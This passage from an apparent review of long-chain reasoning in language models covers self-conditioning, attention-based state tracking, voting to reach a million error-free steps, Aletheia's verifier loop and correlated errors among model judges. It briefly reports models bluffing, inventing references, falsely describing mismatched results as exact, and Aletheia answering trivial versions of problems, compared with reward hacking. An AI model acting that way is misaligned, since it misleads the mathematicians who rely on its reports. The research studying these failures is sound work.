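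Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such data cannot support that conclusion either. The same curve can come from a mixture of tasks with constant but different failure rates or from one in which the rate rises within each task. Tasks clearly differ in difficulty. When an agent attempted the same METR task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

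### A task that requires only execution

To test whether accuracy changes along a chain of steps, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a number from −99 to 99. In each message, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

They first tested seven open models without letting them write out any reasoning. These were versions of Qwen3 and Gemma3 with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 steps. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would have taken 69 steps to fall that far.

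Per-step accuracy fell as the runs went on. The researchers counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier errors carried forward could not alone explain the fall. The models stayed almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only add two numbers. Most of the difficulty came from keeping a running total while doing both.

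### Self-conditioning

The fall in accuracy could be due to the increasing length of the text the model reads or to the growing number of its own mistakes in that text. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at step 100.

Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, so length alone reduced it somewhat. It fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. This further drop is due to *self-conditioning*, a model's tendency to make more errors once the text it reads contains its own earlier errors. The researchers suggest that this happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

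Larger models had the same problem. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were almost perfect at step 100 after a correct history but less accurate after one with errors. In a related experiment, *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) has models track letters as they move between boxes and replaces one written arrangement with a wrong one. Larger models follow their written steps more, which helps when the steps are right but can carry an error forward.

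Some simple remedies helped only partly. Showing the model only its most recent answers improved accuracy, but this works because each step needs only the latest total. Telling Gemma3 to recheck earlier totals helped at first, but the rechecking then used up the space available for text. The Qwen3 models that reason in writing gained almost nothing from the same instructions and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

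Training models to reason in writing before each answer made a much larger difference. Qwen3 models with this training were as accurate at step 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the errors did not lower their accuracy. This result is less reassuring for proofs, because later steps have to use earlier results.

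Written reasoning also let models complete much longer chains of steps within a single answer. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and measured the most words they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. By the basic formula, GPT-5's score corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini's to about one in 540. These scores are from 2025, and newer models have replaced all three.

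Later experiments show that written reasoning does not always protect a model from earlier errors. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models received a wrong draft solution to a puzzle in which four numbers must be combined to make 24. GPT-OSS-20B did much worse than without a draft, even when it had correctly judged the draft wrong. Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than without a draft. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that seven open models often repeated wrong answers already in the conversation and became more susceptible as the mistakes accumulated.

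Earlier errors matter in practical work too. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, point out that low success on a long task is weak evidence of this by itself. An agent that fixes each of four bugs 80% of the time will fix all four only 41% of the time, even if no bug becomes harder. A better test compares the same bugs under two conditions. They cite ChainSWE, a set of 304 bugs arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

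Deleting an error from the text may not help if its consequences remain. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026), removing a failed step from the text before the agent retried did not raise its success rate, and the agent tended to repeat the failed action. A mathematician can make a similar mistake by correcting K in the sampling proof without recalculating the N and δ that depend on it.

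### Measurements from 2026

More recent tests confirm that models do worse on long chains of steps, although most omit the newest commercial models. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps, with every operation spelled out. Average accuracy fell from 63% on the shortest procedures to 20% on the longest.

The basic formula would have predicted a much steeper fall. A success rate of 63% after 5 steps implies a per-step accuracy of about 91%, which would leave only 0.02% of 95-step procedures correct. The averages fall more slowly because they combine strong and weak models and easier and harder operations, as in the example of easy and hard chains. Accuracy was 35 percentage points higher for addition and subtraction than for multiplication and division.

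Panda and colleagues also checked the intermediate values for the ten models that usually showed their work. On average, these models completed 89% of a 5-step procedure before their first wrong step, compared with 28% of a 95-step procedure. Most first errors were arithmetic slips, but the share that involved using the wrong value, swapping two values or skipping a step grew from 22.5% to 36.3%. Accuracy fell by 24 percentage points when steps could use values from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent one. Proofs often depend on values from much further back.

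Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, also tested commercial models. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. The models had to apply one rule per message, and a run ended at the first mistake. Performance dropped sharply after about 20 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, ahead of the newer GPT-5.4, but from 60 steps onward fewer than 25% of its runs were still correct.

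Lima and colleagues describe this as getting a step right only about 25% of the time. But the figure is the share of runs with no mistake through step 60, and a constant per-step accuracy of 97.7% would produce it. They also left the models at their default settings, so the ranking may partly reflect how much each one reasons by default.

The models did better when they could see the full history than when they saw only the current tape. Each run stopped at the first error, so the history was always correct. This may be why the result differs from the finding that a shorter history helps. Together, the two results suggest that a correct history helps a model and a faulty one hurts it.

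Accuracy on a step can also depend on how much work surrounds it. In four experiments on two open reasoning models, Zhao gave the same problem at two lengths and compared accuracy on the steps shared by both versions. Doubling the number of steps lowered average accuracy on the shared steps in every experiment. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of data in the prompt. When the lists stayed the same length, asking for more steps made little difference to one model but still lowered the accuracy of the other. A model might therefore make more errors on a lemma inside a long paper than on the same lemma by itself, even if it has made no earlier mistakes.

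The newest systems also have trouble with long chains, at least on tasks that require design as well as execution. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asks models to write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event causes the next. On 13-stage sequences, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code scored about a fifth of their scores on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra held up much better when run through Codex CLI, a program that lets it run code. Because the scores also depend on how well the models design the scenes, they do not give an error rate for execution.

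### A million steps without an error

Error correction can make very long chains possible even with an unremarkable model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1 mini to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that made one error per 1,000 moves would make about a thousand mistakes on average.

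The researchers used a separate call to the model for each move, giving it the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but none of the earlier history. They sampled several answers for each move and accepted the first one to get three votes ahead of every other. They also threw out answers that were too long or had the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong. The system made every move correctly.

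The mathematics of the voting explains why so few votes are enough. Suppose the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If each answer has a 99.9% chance of being right and the winning answer must lead by three votes, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so there is a 99.9% chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right. If each answer has a 99% chance of being right, a lead of three gives only a 34% chance of a perfect solution, but a lead of four gives 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a lead of three, the system needs at least three answers per move, or more than three million in total.

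This method requires someone to divide the task into small steps and supply a strategy that works. At every step, the right answer has to be more likely than any wrong one, and errors must not be too strongly correlated between samples. In an early test on 10,000 moves, two independent runs never made an error on the same move. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

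### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

Adding more votes makes the result worse when a model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one. If the right answer has a probability of only 40% on each vote, it wins 23% of the time when winning requires a lead of three votes, and less than 2% of the time when it requires a lead of ten.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in a much shorter puzzle, Checkers Jumping. It has n red and n blue pieces in a row with one empty cell, and the player has to swap the positions of the two colors. Pushkin and Abbé gave OpenAI's o4-mini a correct strategy and compared three methods. The first handles each move in a separate call, the second adds voting, and the third is their own method, LEAD.

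| Method | Solved with n = 11 (143 moves) | Solved with n = 12 (168 moves) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate moves | 14% | 0% |
| Separate moves with voting | 76% | 16% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% |

Most moves were easy, but from n = 12 onward o4-mini got some moves wrong more than half the time. It usually chose the right move and then wrote down the resulting position incorrectly. On two of the hardest moves, the main error was leaving one piece out of a long row of red pieces. An average error rate would hide this problem, since one move that the model nearly always gets wrong is enough to ruin the solution.

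LEAD first gets several independent answers from the model and accepts the answer if they all agree. Otherwise, it has the model work out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. It discards sequences that contradict the moves already made and takes a vote among the rest. Looking further ahead can reveal that a position leads to a contradiction.

The starting point can matter a lot. With n = 15, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started at that move, and every time when it started two moves earlier. But at n = 12, LEAD used more than four times as much text as voting on separate moves. It can also accept a wrong answer if all the first samples agree on it.

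Which moves were hard varied from model to model. This supports Idrissi's practice of asking several models to check an argument, since a second model may catch errors the first one misses. Repeated samples from a single model are weaker evidence that an argument is correct, even when they all agree.

### How these tasks compare with proofs

The puzzles and arithmetic tasks resemble routine parts of a proof. Each step is easy, but it depends on earlier results, which the writer has to keep up to date. An undetected mistake can invalidate everything that follows. Leaving one piece out of a long row is like skipping one case in a long list of similar ones.

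But the position in a puzzle fits on one line and contains everything the next move needs, while a proof has no such complete summary. A method that discards earlier text could lose a bound from page 2 that the proof needs on page 30. A proof may also require changing earlier choices, as with K in the sampling proof, whereas a player never has to revise a correct move.

Proof steps are also harder to check. A program can compare two Tower of Hanoi moves exactly, but the same step of a proof can be written in very different ways, and a small change, such as swapping the order of quantifiers, can alter its meaning. Voting on proof steps would therefore require a reliable way to judge whether two statements mean the same thing. The steps also vary more in difficulty, and nobody supplies the correct way to divide the work.

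Proofs also have some advantages over puzzles. Many inequalities can still hold when a constant is wrong, while an error in a running total usually makes the final answer wrong. Mathematicians can test a lemma on special cases, and they can often find another argument for a step that fails. An error rate measured on a puzzle could therefore be too high or too low for a proof of the same length.

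## How a language model keeps track of details

Suppose a long proof sets C = 4/ε at line 12 and uses C again at line 400. At line 180, the author may have written "replace C by 8/ε" because a lemma requires a larger constant, so the value at line 12 is out of date. The author may also set ε = 1/n at line 400 and claim that an error of size C/n tends to zero. That claim is false, because C is now 8n and C/n equals 8 for every n.

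A person who reaches line 400 of a proof has usually forgotten the exact wording of line 12, because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. They might remember that C is a constant but forget what it depends on. They can look back, but this takes effort, and people skip it when they feel sure. A language model receives the whole text as input each time it writes a word, so line 12 is still available at line 400. The model can still make mistakes by retrieving the wrong line or ignoring what C depends on.

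### Looking up earlier text

Models find earlier text through *attention*, the central operation of the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. A model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes three lists of numbers: a query, which represents the information needed at that point; a key, which other tokens' queries can match; and a value, which carries content. To produce the next token, the model compares the current query q with the key k_j of every token j so far. The score s_j = q·k_j/√d is high when the two match well, where d is the length of the lists. Token j then receives the share of attention

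a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n)),

and the lookup returns the average of all the values, weighted by these shares. A large model does many such lookups in parallel and repeats them over dozens of layers.

The exponentials let one good match stand out from a lot of unrelated text. If the definition of C has a score of 10 and 5,000 other tokens have a score of 0, the definition receives 81% of the attention. Doubling the unrelated text only reduces this to 69%. But if the original text contains a second definition of C, also with a score of 10, each definition receives 45%, and the lookup returns a blend of the two.

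Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested five open models with up to 3 billion parameters. Each test text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. When the rest of the text was neutral, four of the five models were right at least 96% of the time, one of them even at 32,000 tokens. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, sentences about the codes of other things lowered accuracy only slightly. But if at least one sentence gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 25% and 52%. The attention on the correct sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' performance, while length explained 2% to 8%.

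Part of this drop was unavoidable. The texts gave no rule for choosing between two codes for the river, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. In a proof, however, the latest statement about C is the one that applies.

### When a constant changes

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models by assigning several values to the same variable and asking for the current one. Of 333 wrong answers from the open model Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were earlier values of the right variable. GPT-4o and models with about 70 billion parameters handled more changes but still made errors after 64 earlier values. The same models answered every 320-line prompt correctly when the variable never changed. So even models from 2024 can easily retrieve a constant that stays as line 12 defined it, but they have difficulty with constants that the proof keeps enlarging.

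Newer models handle simple reassignment much better. With 256 earlier values and brief written reasoning, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Newer models still often fail on more complicated histories. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved items such as parcels among 16 slots, with each operation depending on earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the final contents of a slot correctly in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, although nine of Opus's failures were answers that reached the length limit. Both were always right when given the final state directly. By the basic formula, these scores correspond to roughly one error in 1,400 operations for GPT-5.6 Sol and one in 2,600 for Opus. The true error rates could be higher, because some errors would not affect the slot the question asked about.

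Opus made more mistakes on the logs when an operation's effect was delayed. In 17 logs, an operation counted only if a later line confirmed it. Opus answered 12 of these correctly, compared with 16 when each effect appeared where it happened. Mathematicians create the same kind of delay when they write that δ "will be chosen later".

As old values accumulate, they can together draw more attention than the current value, even though it is still in the text. In a simplified calculation, if the current value has an attention score 2 higher than each of k old values, its share of the attention given to all these values is e²/(e² + k). That is 88% with one old value, 51% with seven and 10% with 64.

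Guo and colleagues also checked for this inside open models. Even when a model answered with an old value, a simple classifier could usually read the current one from its internal state, so the model had not lost the information. When they shifted the models' attention from the old values to the current one, accuracy rose from 42% to 89% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 5% to 81% in Mistral-7B, though a cruder version of the adjustment barely helped Qwen2.5-14B. This is good evidence that misdirected attention causes the errors in some small models. It is only a conjecture for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus, because the researchers could not inspect those models.

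Models seem to hold on to old information more than people do. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models long lists that repeatedly assigned new values to 46 categories. With three values per category, the models recalled the latest one 94% of the time on average. With 300, they recalled the latest value only 3% of the time but the first value 25% of the time. Every model did better overall on first values than on latest ones, though the gap was small for Claude Opus 4.5. In people, new information usually disrupts old information more than the reverse. The lists contained up to 13,800 assignments, far more than a normal proof, so the 3% result is weak evidence of how well models track a constant that changes twice.

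Which old value a model returns depends on the test. Guo and colleagues mostly saw recent values, while Chattaraj and Raj saw early ones when there were few updates. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that models wrongly returned recent values at first, then progressively older ones as updates accumulated.

There may also be a theoretical reason why changing constants are hard to track. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks tasks by how a program assigns its variables. The easiest tasks have variables that never change (in a proof, "let C = 4/ε"). Next come tasks with variables that can change ("now take C = 8/ε instead"), and harder still are tasks where a variable's new value depends on its old one ("replace C by 2C"). The paper shows that some tasks with changing variables fall outside the class of problems that transformers are thought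 to handle on inputs longer than those they were trained on.

Authors often number their constants C_1, C_2 and so on to avoid reassigning C, but long lists cause other mistakes. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how nine open models answer questions like "Who loves pie?" after a list of people and foods. The models relied partly on an item's position in the list. With 20 items, this signal was precise at both ends of the list but not in the middle, where it often pointed to a neighboring item. Other signals, tied to the words themselves, usually corrected it. If models track constants in a proof the same way, one that needs C_9 could retrieve the value of C_10, much as a person can read the wrong row of a table.

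### Writing as memory

A careful author restates C just before using it, and a model can do the same. Attention can look up anything the model has written, so written reasoning serves as external memory.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested whether a language model uses the intermediate values it writes down. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters to write out multiplications. Deleting the words and keeping only the numbers and symbols hardly affected its accuracy. When they altered a number in the working, later steps often changed to match, which showed that the model was using the values it had written. For instance, changing a carry from 2 to 4 changed the model's result for 8493 × 7 from 59451 to 59471. But when the model multiplied a number by 1, it often just copied the number and ignored an altered carry. So when a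 model writes "with C as above" in a proof, it may not use the value of C in the steps that follow.

Writing helps most when the model records everything the next step needs. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4 and the larger Llama 3 model could follow long series of updates by noting intermediate results, while older and smaller models lost track. In *Debugging code world models* (2026), a model tracked variables through a series of swaps by writing out all their values after each one. It kept the values right for hundreds of steps when it was given the correct swaps, but when it had to produce the swaps itself, it occasionally wrote a wrong one, and everything after that was wrong.

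A reminder adds little to the length of a model's proof. "Recall that C = 8/ε" takes about ten tokens, which adds 0.05% to a proof of 20,000 tokens. A person needs time and concentration to write the same line. Restating 30 quantities on each of 400 lines, however, would take a model about 120,000 tokens. *LEAPS* (2026) reports that many models used up their whole output allowance by working through every operation one at a time. Reminders can also do harm if C changes later, because each earlier reminder is another copy of the old value that the model may use by mistake.

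### Fatigue and length

A language model's accuracy often falls as the text in front of it gets longer. This is not fatigue in the literal sense, because the model runs the same layers for each token at line 400 as at line 10 and carries nothing over from earlier work except that text.

In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 very repetitive tasks, such as replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. They switched off tools such as code execution. In all 19 combinations of model and task, the chance of a perfect answer fell faster with length than the basic formula predicts. Accuracy stayed high up to a certain length, from 7 to 344 items depending on the model and task, and then collapsed.

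One formula that fits the results is exp(−βN·α^(N−1)), where N is the number of items, β is a basic error rate and α is slightly above 1. With β = 0.0001 and α = 1.05, the formula predicts that a model will get 95% of 50-item strings completely right, but only 29% of 100-item strings. If the error rate were constant, 95% at 50 items would imply 90% at 100. Other formulas fit about as well, and Hou and colleagues leave the cause open. They also put ten problems in each prompt, so the models did ten times as much work per prompt as the stated lengths suggest.

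Panda and colleagues measured averages that fell more slowly than the basic formula predicts. But those averages combine results from different models and from operations of varying difficulty, whereas each of Hou's curves is for one model on one task.

Researchers disagree about whether length alone lowers accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question. With 30,000 tokens in each prompt, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24%. Accuracy also fell when the researchers hid the irrelevant text from attention but kept the distance it created between the facts and the question. Liu questions that last test because, in the river experiment, one model's accuracy dropped 46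 percentage points when neutral text was hidden but did not drop when the text was visible. Hiding text creates gaps that don't occur in training, which may itself lower accuracy. But Liu also found that long stretches of blank space lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions. A model may therefore find a constant easily in a long text and still have more trouble reasoning with it than it would in a short one.

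Length also affects how well newer models do practical tasks. On the agent tasks in *LOCA-bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 was 96% accurate with 8,000 tokens of context, and most models exceeded 70%. The differences in accuracy grew from about 32,000 tokens on, and at greater lengths the best commercial models were two to three times as accurate as the open ones.

A model's decline therefore comes from the text rather than the hours it has worked, so a new, shorter text can reverse it. Du and colleagues had GPT-4o recite the relevant facts and then answer from a short prompt containing them, which improved its results on a long-text test by up to 4%. A mathematician could similarly give a model one lemma with its definitions and the current constants. This works only if the shorter text includes everything the model needs, and choosing what to include also requires keeping track of details.

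### What training rewards

Problems with lookup and length can lead a model to use the wrong C, but they don't explain why it would confidently write a false line when a step fails, as Litt complained. A likely reason is how developers train models to reason.

Much of this training is *reinforcement learning*. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program scores them, and the developers adjust the model to make it more likely to write solutions like the high-scoring ones. Often the program only compares the final answer with a known one, which takes little computation and needs no human reader. This should favor keeping careful track of details, because a dropped factor of 2 usually makes the final answer wrong. It should also favor habits such as restating values and rechecking calculations, if they lead to more correct answers. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the models'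 accuracy with details comes from this training, because companies publish little about it.

A program that checks only the answer also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to get the answer right. The false formula for 2/ζ(s) that Brent describes gives the correct coefficient for every n below 30. A model that used it to find the coefficient for n = 12 would correctly answer 0, and training would make that faulty reasoning more likely.

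How often this happens depends on how easy it is to be right by accident. Let v be the share of solutions with valid reasoning, all of which reach the right answer, and g the chance that a faulty solution reaches it too. The share of rewarded solutions that are valid is then

v / (v + (1 − v)g).

Suppose 30% of a model's solutions are valid, and 20% of the invalid ones still reach the correct final answer. If training rewards every correct final answer, 68% of the rewarded solutions are valid. For a question that only asks whether a statement is true, about 50% of invalid solutions may reach the correct answer, which lowers the valid share to 46%. A task of the form "prove that ..." has no final answer to compare, so the developers need something that checks the steps, such as a proof assistant or another model.

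In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) noticed that the model used in Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, could often find flaws in a solution that it had missed while writing it, provided that it read the solution without the reasoning that led to it. They suggest that training may encourage the model to guess or bluff while it is solving a problem, or that a long line of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look well supported. They did not run an experiment to separate the two explanations, so both remain conjectures. The second resembles self-conditioning, except that the misleading text can be persuasive without containing an obvious error.

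### Aletheia

Aletheia turns this observation into a procedure. It uses a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think model in three roles and works entirely in ordinary mathematical language:

1. The Generator writes a candidate solution.
2. The Verifier reads the solution and looks for flaws.
3. The Reviser changes the solution in response.

The exchange continues until the Verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a fixed number of attempts. In the second case, Aletheia reports that it has failed. Aletheia can also search the web and run code.

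On 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, human experts gave Aletheia 95.1%. Deep Think had scored 65.7% in July 2025. Part of the gain came from a stronger underlying model. Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of the 30 problems and scored 98.3% on those. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. Howlett reports that in the first round of First Proof, Aletheia seemed to prove six of ten unpublished lemmas, though experts disagree about one of the proofs.

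The results on open problems were much weaker. In December 2025 the researchers ran an earlier version of Aletheia on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős that a website listed as open. It returned 212 solutions, and mathematicians could clearly judge 200 of them. Of those, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a different, often trivial, question from the one Erdős meant. Only 13 correctly answered the intended question, and several of those answers were already in the literature.

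If none of the 488 attempts that Aletheia held back was correct, the Verifier still stopped about 78% of the flawed ones. But correct solutions were so rare that the 22% of flawed attempts it missed outnumbered them by two to one. On Olympiad problems, where most attempts are good, a verifier of the same quality would leave few errors. How far a reader can trust an approved proof therefore depends on how hard the problem was, as well as on the share of errors the system catches.

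The 50 trivial answers had valid proofs, so a verifier that looked only for false steps could not catch them. Feng and colleagues compare this to *reward hacking*, in which an AI system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

Feng and colleagues also ran Deep Think by itself on the 13 problems that Aletheia had answered correctly. Deep Think solved eight while using about twice as much computing power. This suggests that the loop helps, but the comparison favors Aletheia because it includes only problems that Aletheia got right.

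Letting the model run Python code reduced its calculation errors only slightly, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that it was already good at calculation. Its more common error was inventing references to the literature.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

The Generator and the Verifier use the same underlying model, so the Verifier may miss the very errors the Generator tends to make. Asking a different company's model helps less than one might expect. Idrissi does not count agreement among models as confirmation because "their errors are not independent."

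Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cost of shared errors. If two checkers wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept it with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept 8% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.64% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both accept 4.8%, more than seven times as many.

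That correlation comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two responses to a prompt was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their formula treats n judges with correlation ρ as equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, which is about 1.4 for these three models. The majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one model.

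Neither study used proofs, and models' verdicts may be less correlated on a proof with a definite error than on a choice between two responses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 13% expected by chance. Using better models does not seem to solve the problem, since more accurate models agreed on their errors more often.

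Choosing models from different families brings only a small benefit. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect, from the internal activity of 15 open models, whether each model treated a claim as true. Errors had a correlation of 0.26 between models from different families, compared with 0.36 within a family, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9% against 9.8%). With another type of classifier, it was slightly higher across families. The accuracy of each checker mattered more than its family. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading commercial models and those of small open models. A vote combining six commercial and five open models was right less often than GPT, Claude and Grok alone on one dataset (91.5% against 93.3%), but more often on the other (71.3% against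 68.0%).

Similar training data is the obvious explanation for shared errors, but the evidence is indirect. Most developers use much of the same public text, so a faulty argument that appears in many textbooks could mislead all of their models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 15 small models made strongly correlated errors when estimating quantities. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this, but the study could not separate two other possible causes, similar text and features of the questions. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the questions were for small models, and the correlation among the leading models hardly changed on one of their two datasets. They also gave three small models extra training by reinforcement learning, which did not make their errors more alike. This is evidence against reinforcement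 learning as the cause, but it does not show that shared data is responsible.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence that an answer is right when there are many possible wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that the most common final answer among independently trained models can be a better guide than a model trained to score each step, as long as the independently trained models' errors are different enough. Five models are unlikely to calculate the same wrong ten-digit number by chance, but they may all judge a flawed proof valid, since there are only two possible verdicts and all five may have missed the same faulty line.

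## Where proofs written by language models go wrong

Proofs written by language models contain calculation errors, such as a wrong sign, and claims presented as known results that are false or that nobody has proved. A reader can find a wrong sign by redoing the calculation, but usually has to know the subject to notice a false "standard result". The balance between the two kinds of error seems to have changed as the models have improved.

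### Sums that models could not prove in early 2026

In February 2026 David Bailey of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory asked models from four companies to prove formulas that he and two colleagues had recently found for infinite sums built from H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. The easiest problem was the formula for the sum of H_k/(5k+1)² over all k. In *Experience using AI software to prove Euler sum results*, Bailey (2026) rates these problems as suitable for a good student. His prompt included the formula, so the models had the final result of the calculation from the start.

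Some of the errors were plain algebra. Inside one sum, GPT-5.1 replaced

1/((5k+1)(k+a)) with (1/(5a−1)) · (1/(k+a) − 5/(5k+1)).

The two fractions in the last bracket are the wrong way round. With k = a = 1, the original is 1/12 and the replacement is −1/12, so GPT-5.1 turned a sum of positive terms into a negative number. It also calculated with several divergent sums, which grow without limit and have no value.

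Other errors came from results that the models cited. The free version of ChatGPT used a "known identity" that is false. At the values Bailey tried, one side is about −7.06 and the other about −1.28. DeepSeek used a "known formula" that was too large by a factor of 12 at his test point. The last line of ChatGPT's proof also began with 1 where the formula it was supposed to prove has 5, but the proof described the match as exact.

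On a more general problem, Gemini 3 Pro derived an intermediate formula whose value is more than 94 times too large at one test point. It then gave the correct final formula, which does not follow from the intermediate one, presumably because it was working towards the answer in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 chose a reasonable approach but left a gap in its proof by not showing how it evaluated the key integral.

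Bailey tried few prompts, mostly on one problem, and newer models have replaced all the ones he tested. He also notes that the models rarely checked formulas numerically, although such checks exposed most of the false ones.

### A benchmark of 245 proofs

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, tested models on a much wider range of problems. They collected 200 undergraduate-level problems from course examinations and textbooks, and 45 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying examinations. Every problem requires a complete proof.

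The collection is harder than a typical examination. Several leading models wrote proofs for each candidate problem, another model judged every proof repeatedly, and the researchers dropped problems whose proofs it consistently judged correct. The scores therefore measure how well models do on problems that some of them had already struggled with.

GPT-5.5 did best at its highest reasoning effort, scoring 64.5% on the undergraduate problems and 48.9% on the doctoral ones. At the next setting down, it scored 53.3% and 46.1%, so the extra reasoning helped mainly with the undergraduate problems. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.0% and 40.0%.

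Kong and colleagues also used a model to grade the proofs. They trained it on about 2,000 proofs that experts had annotated and about 1,200 that models had repaired. It checks each proof eight times alongside a reference solution and passes the proof only if all eight checks find it correct. On 94 proofs not used in training, it passed 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85% of the invalid ones.

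These rates make it possible to estimate the true scores. If a share t of a model's proofs is valid, the grader passes a share

0.794t + 0.15(1 − t).

Setting this equal to 0.645 gives t = 77%, and setting it equal to 0.489 gives t = 53%. Both estimates are rough, because 94 proofs is a small sample and the researchers had selected them for being hard to judge. But the grader is probably a little too strict, and GPT-5.5 is probably a little better than its scores indicate.

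### What went wrong in the failed proofs

Kong and colleagues assigned a single category of failure to each failed proof from either GPT-5.5 or Intern-S2-Preview, a much weaker open model with 35 billion parameters.

| Error | GPT-5.5, highest effort | Intern-S2-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged whether the statement is true, or what to prove | 27 | 36 |
| Misread the problem | 14 | 12 |
| Made an assumption without justification | 10 | 16 |
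| Applied a theorem outside its conditions | 2 | 1 |
| Made a logical leap without justification | 13 | 41 |
| Argued in a circle | 4 | 11 |
| Stated a false intermediate fact | 8 | 18 |
| Made a computational slip | 1 | 11 |
| Left out a case, condition or key derivation | 1 | 10 |
| Referred to the wrong earlier step | 1 | 8 |
| Other | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 94 | 177 |

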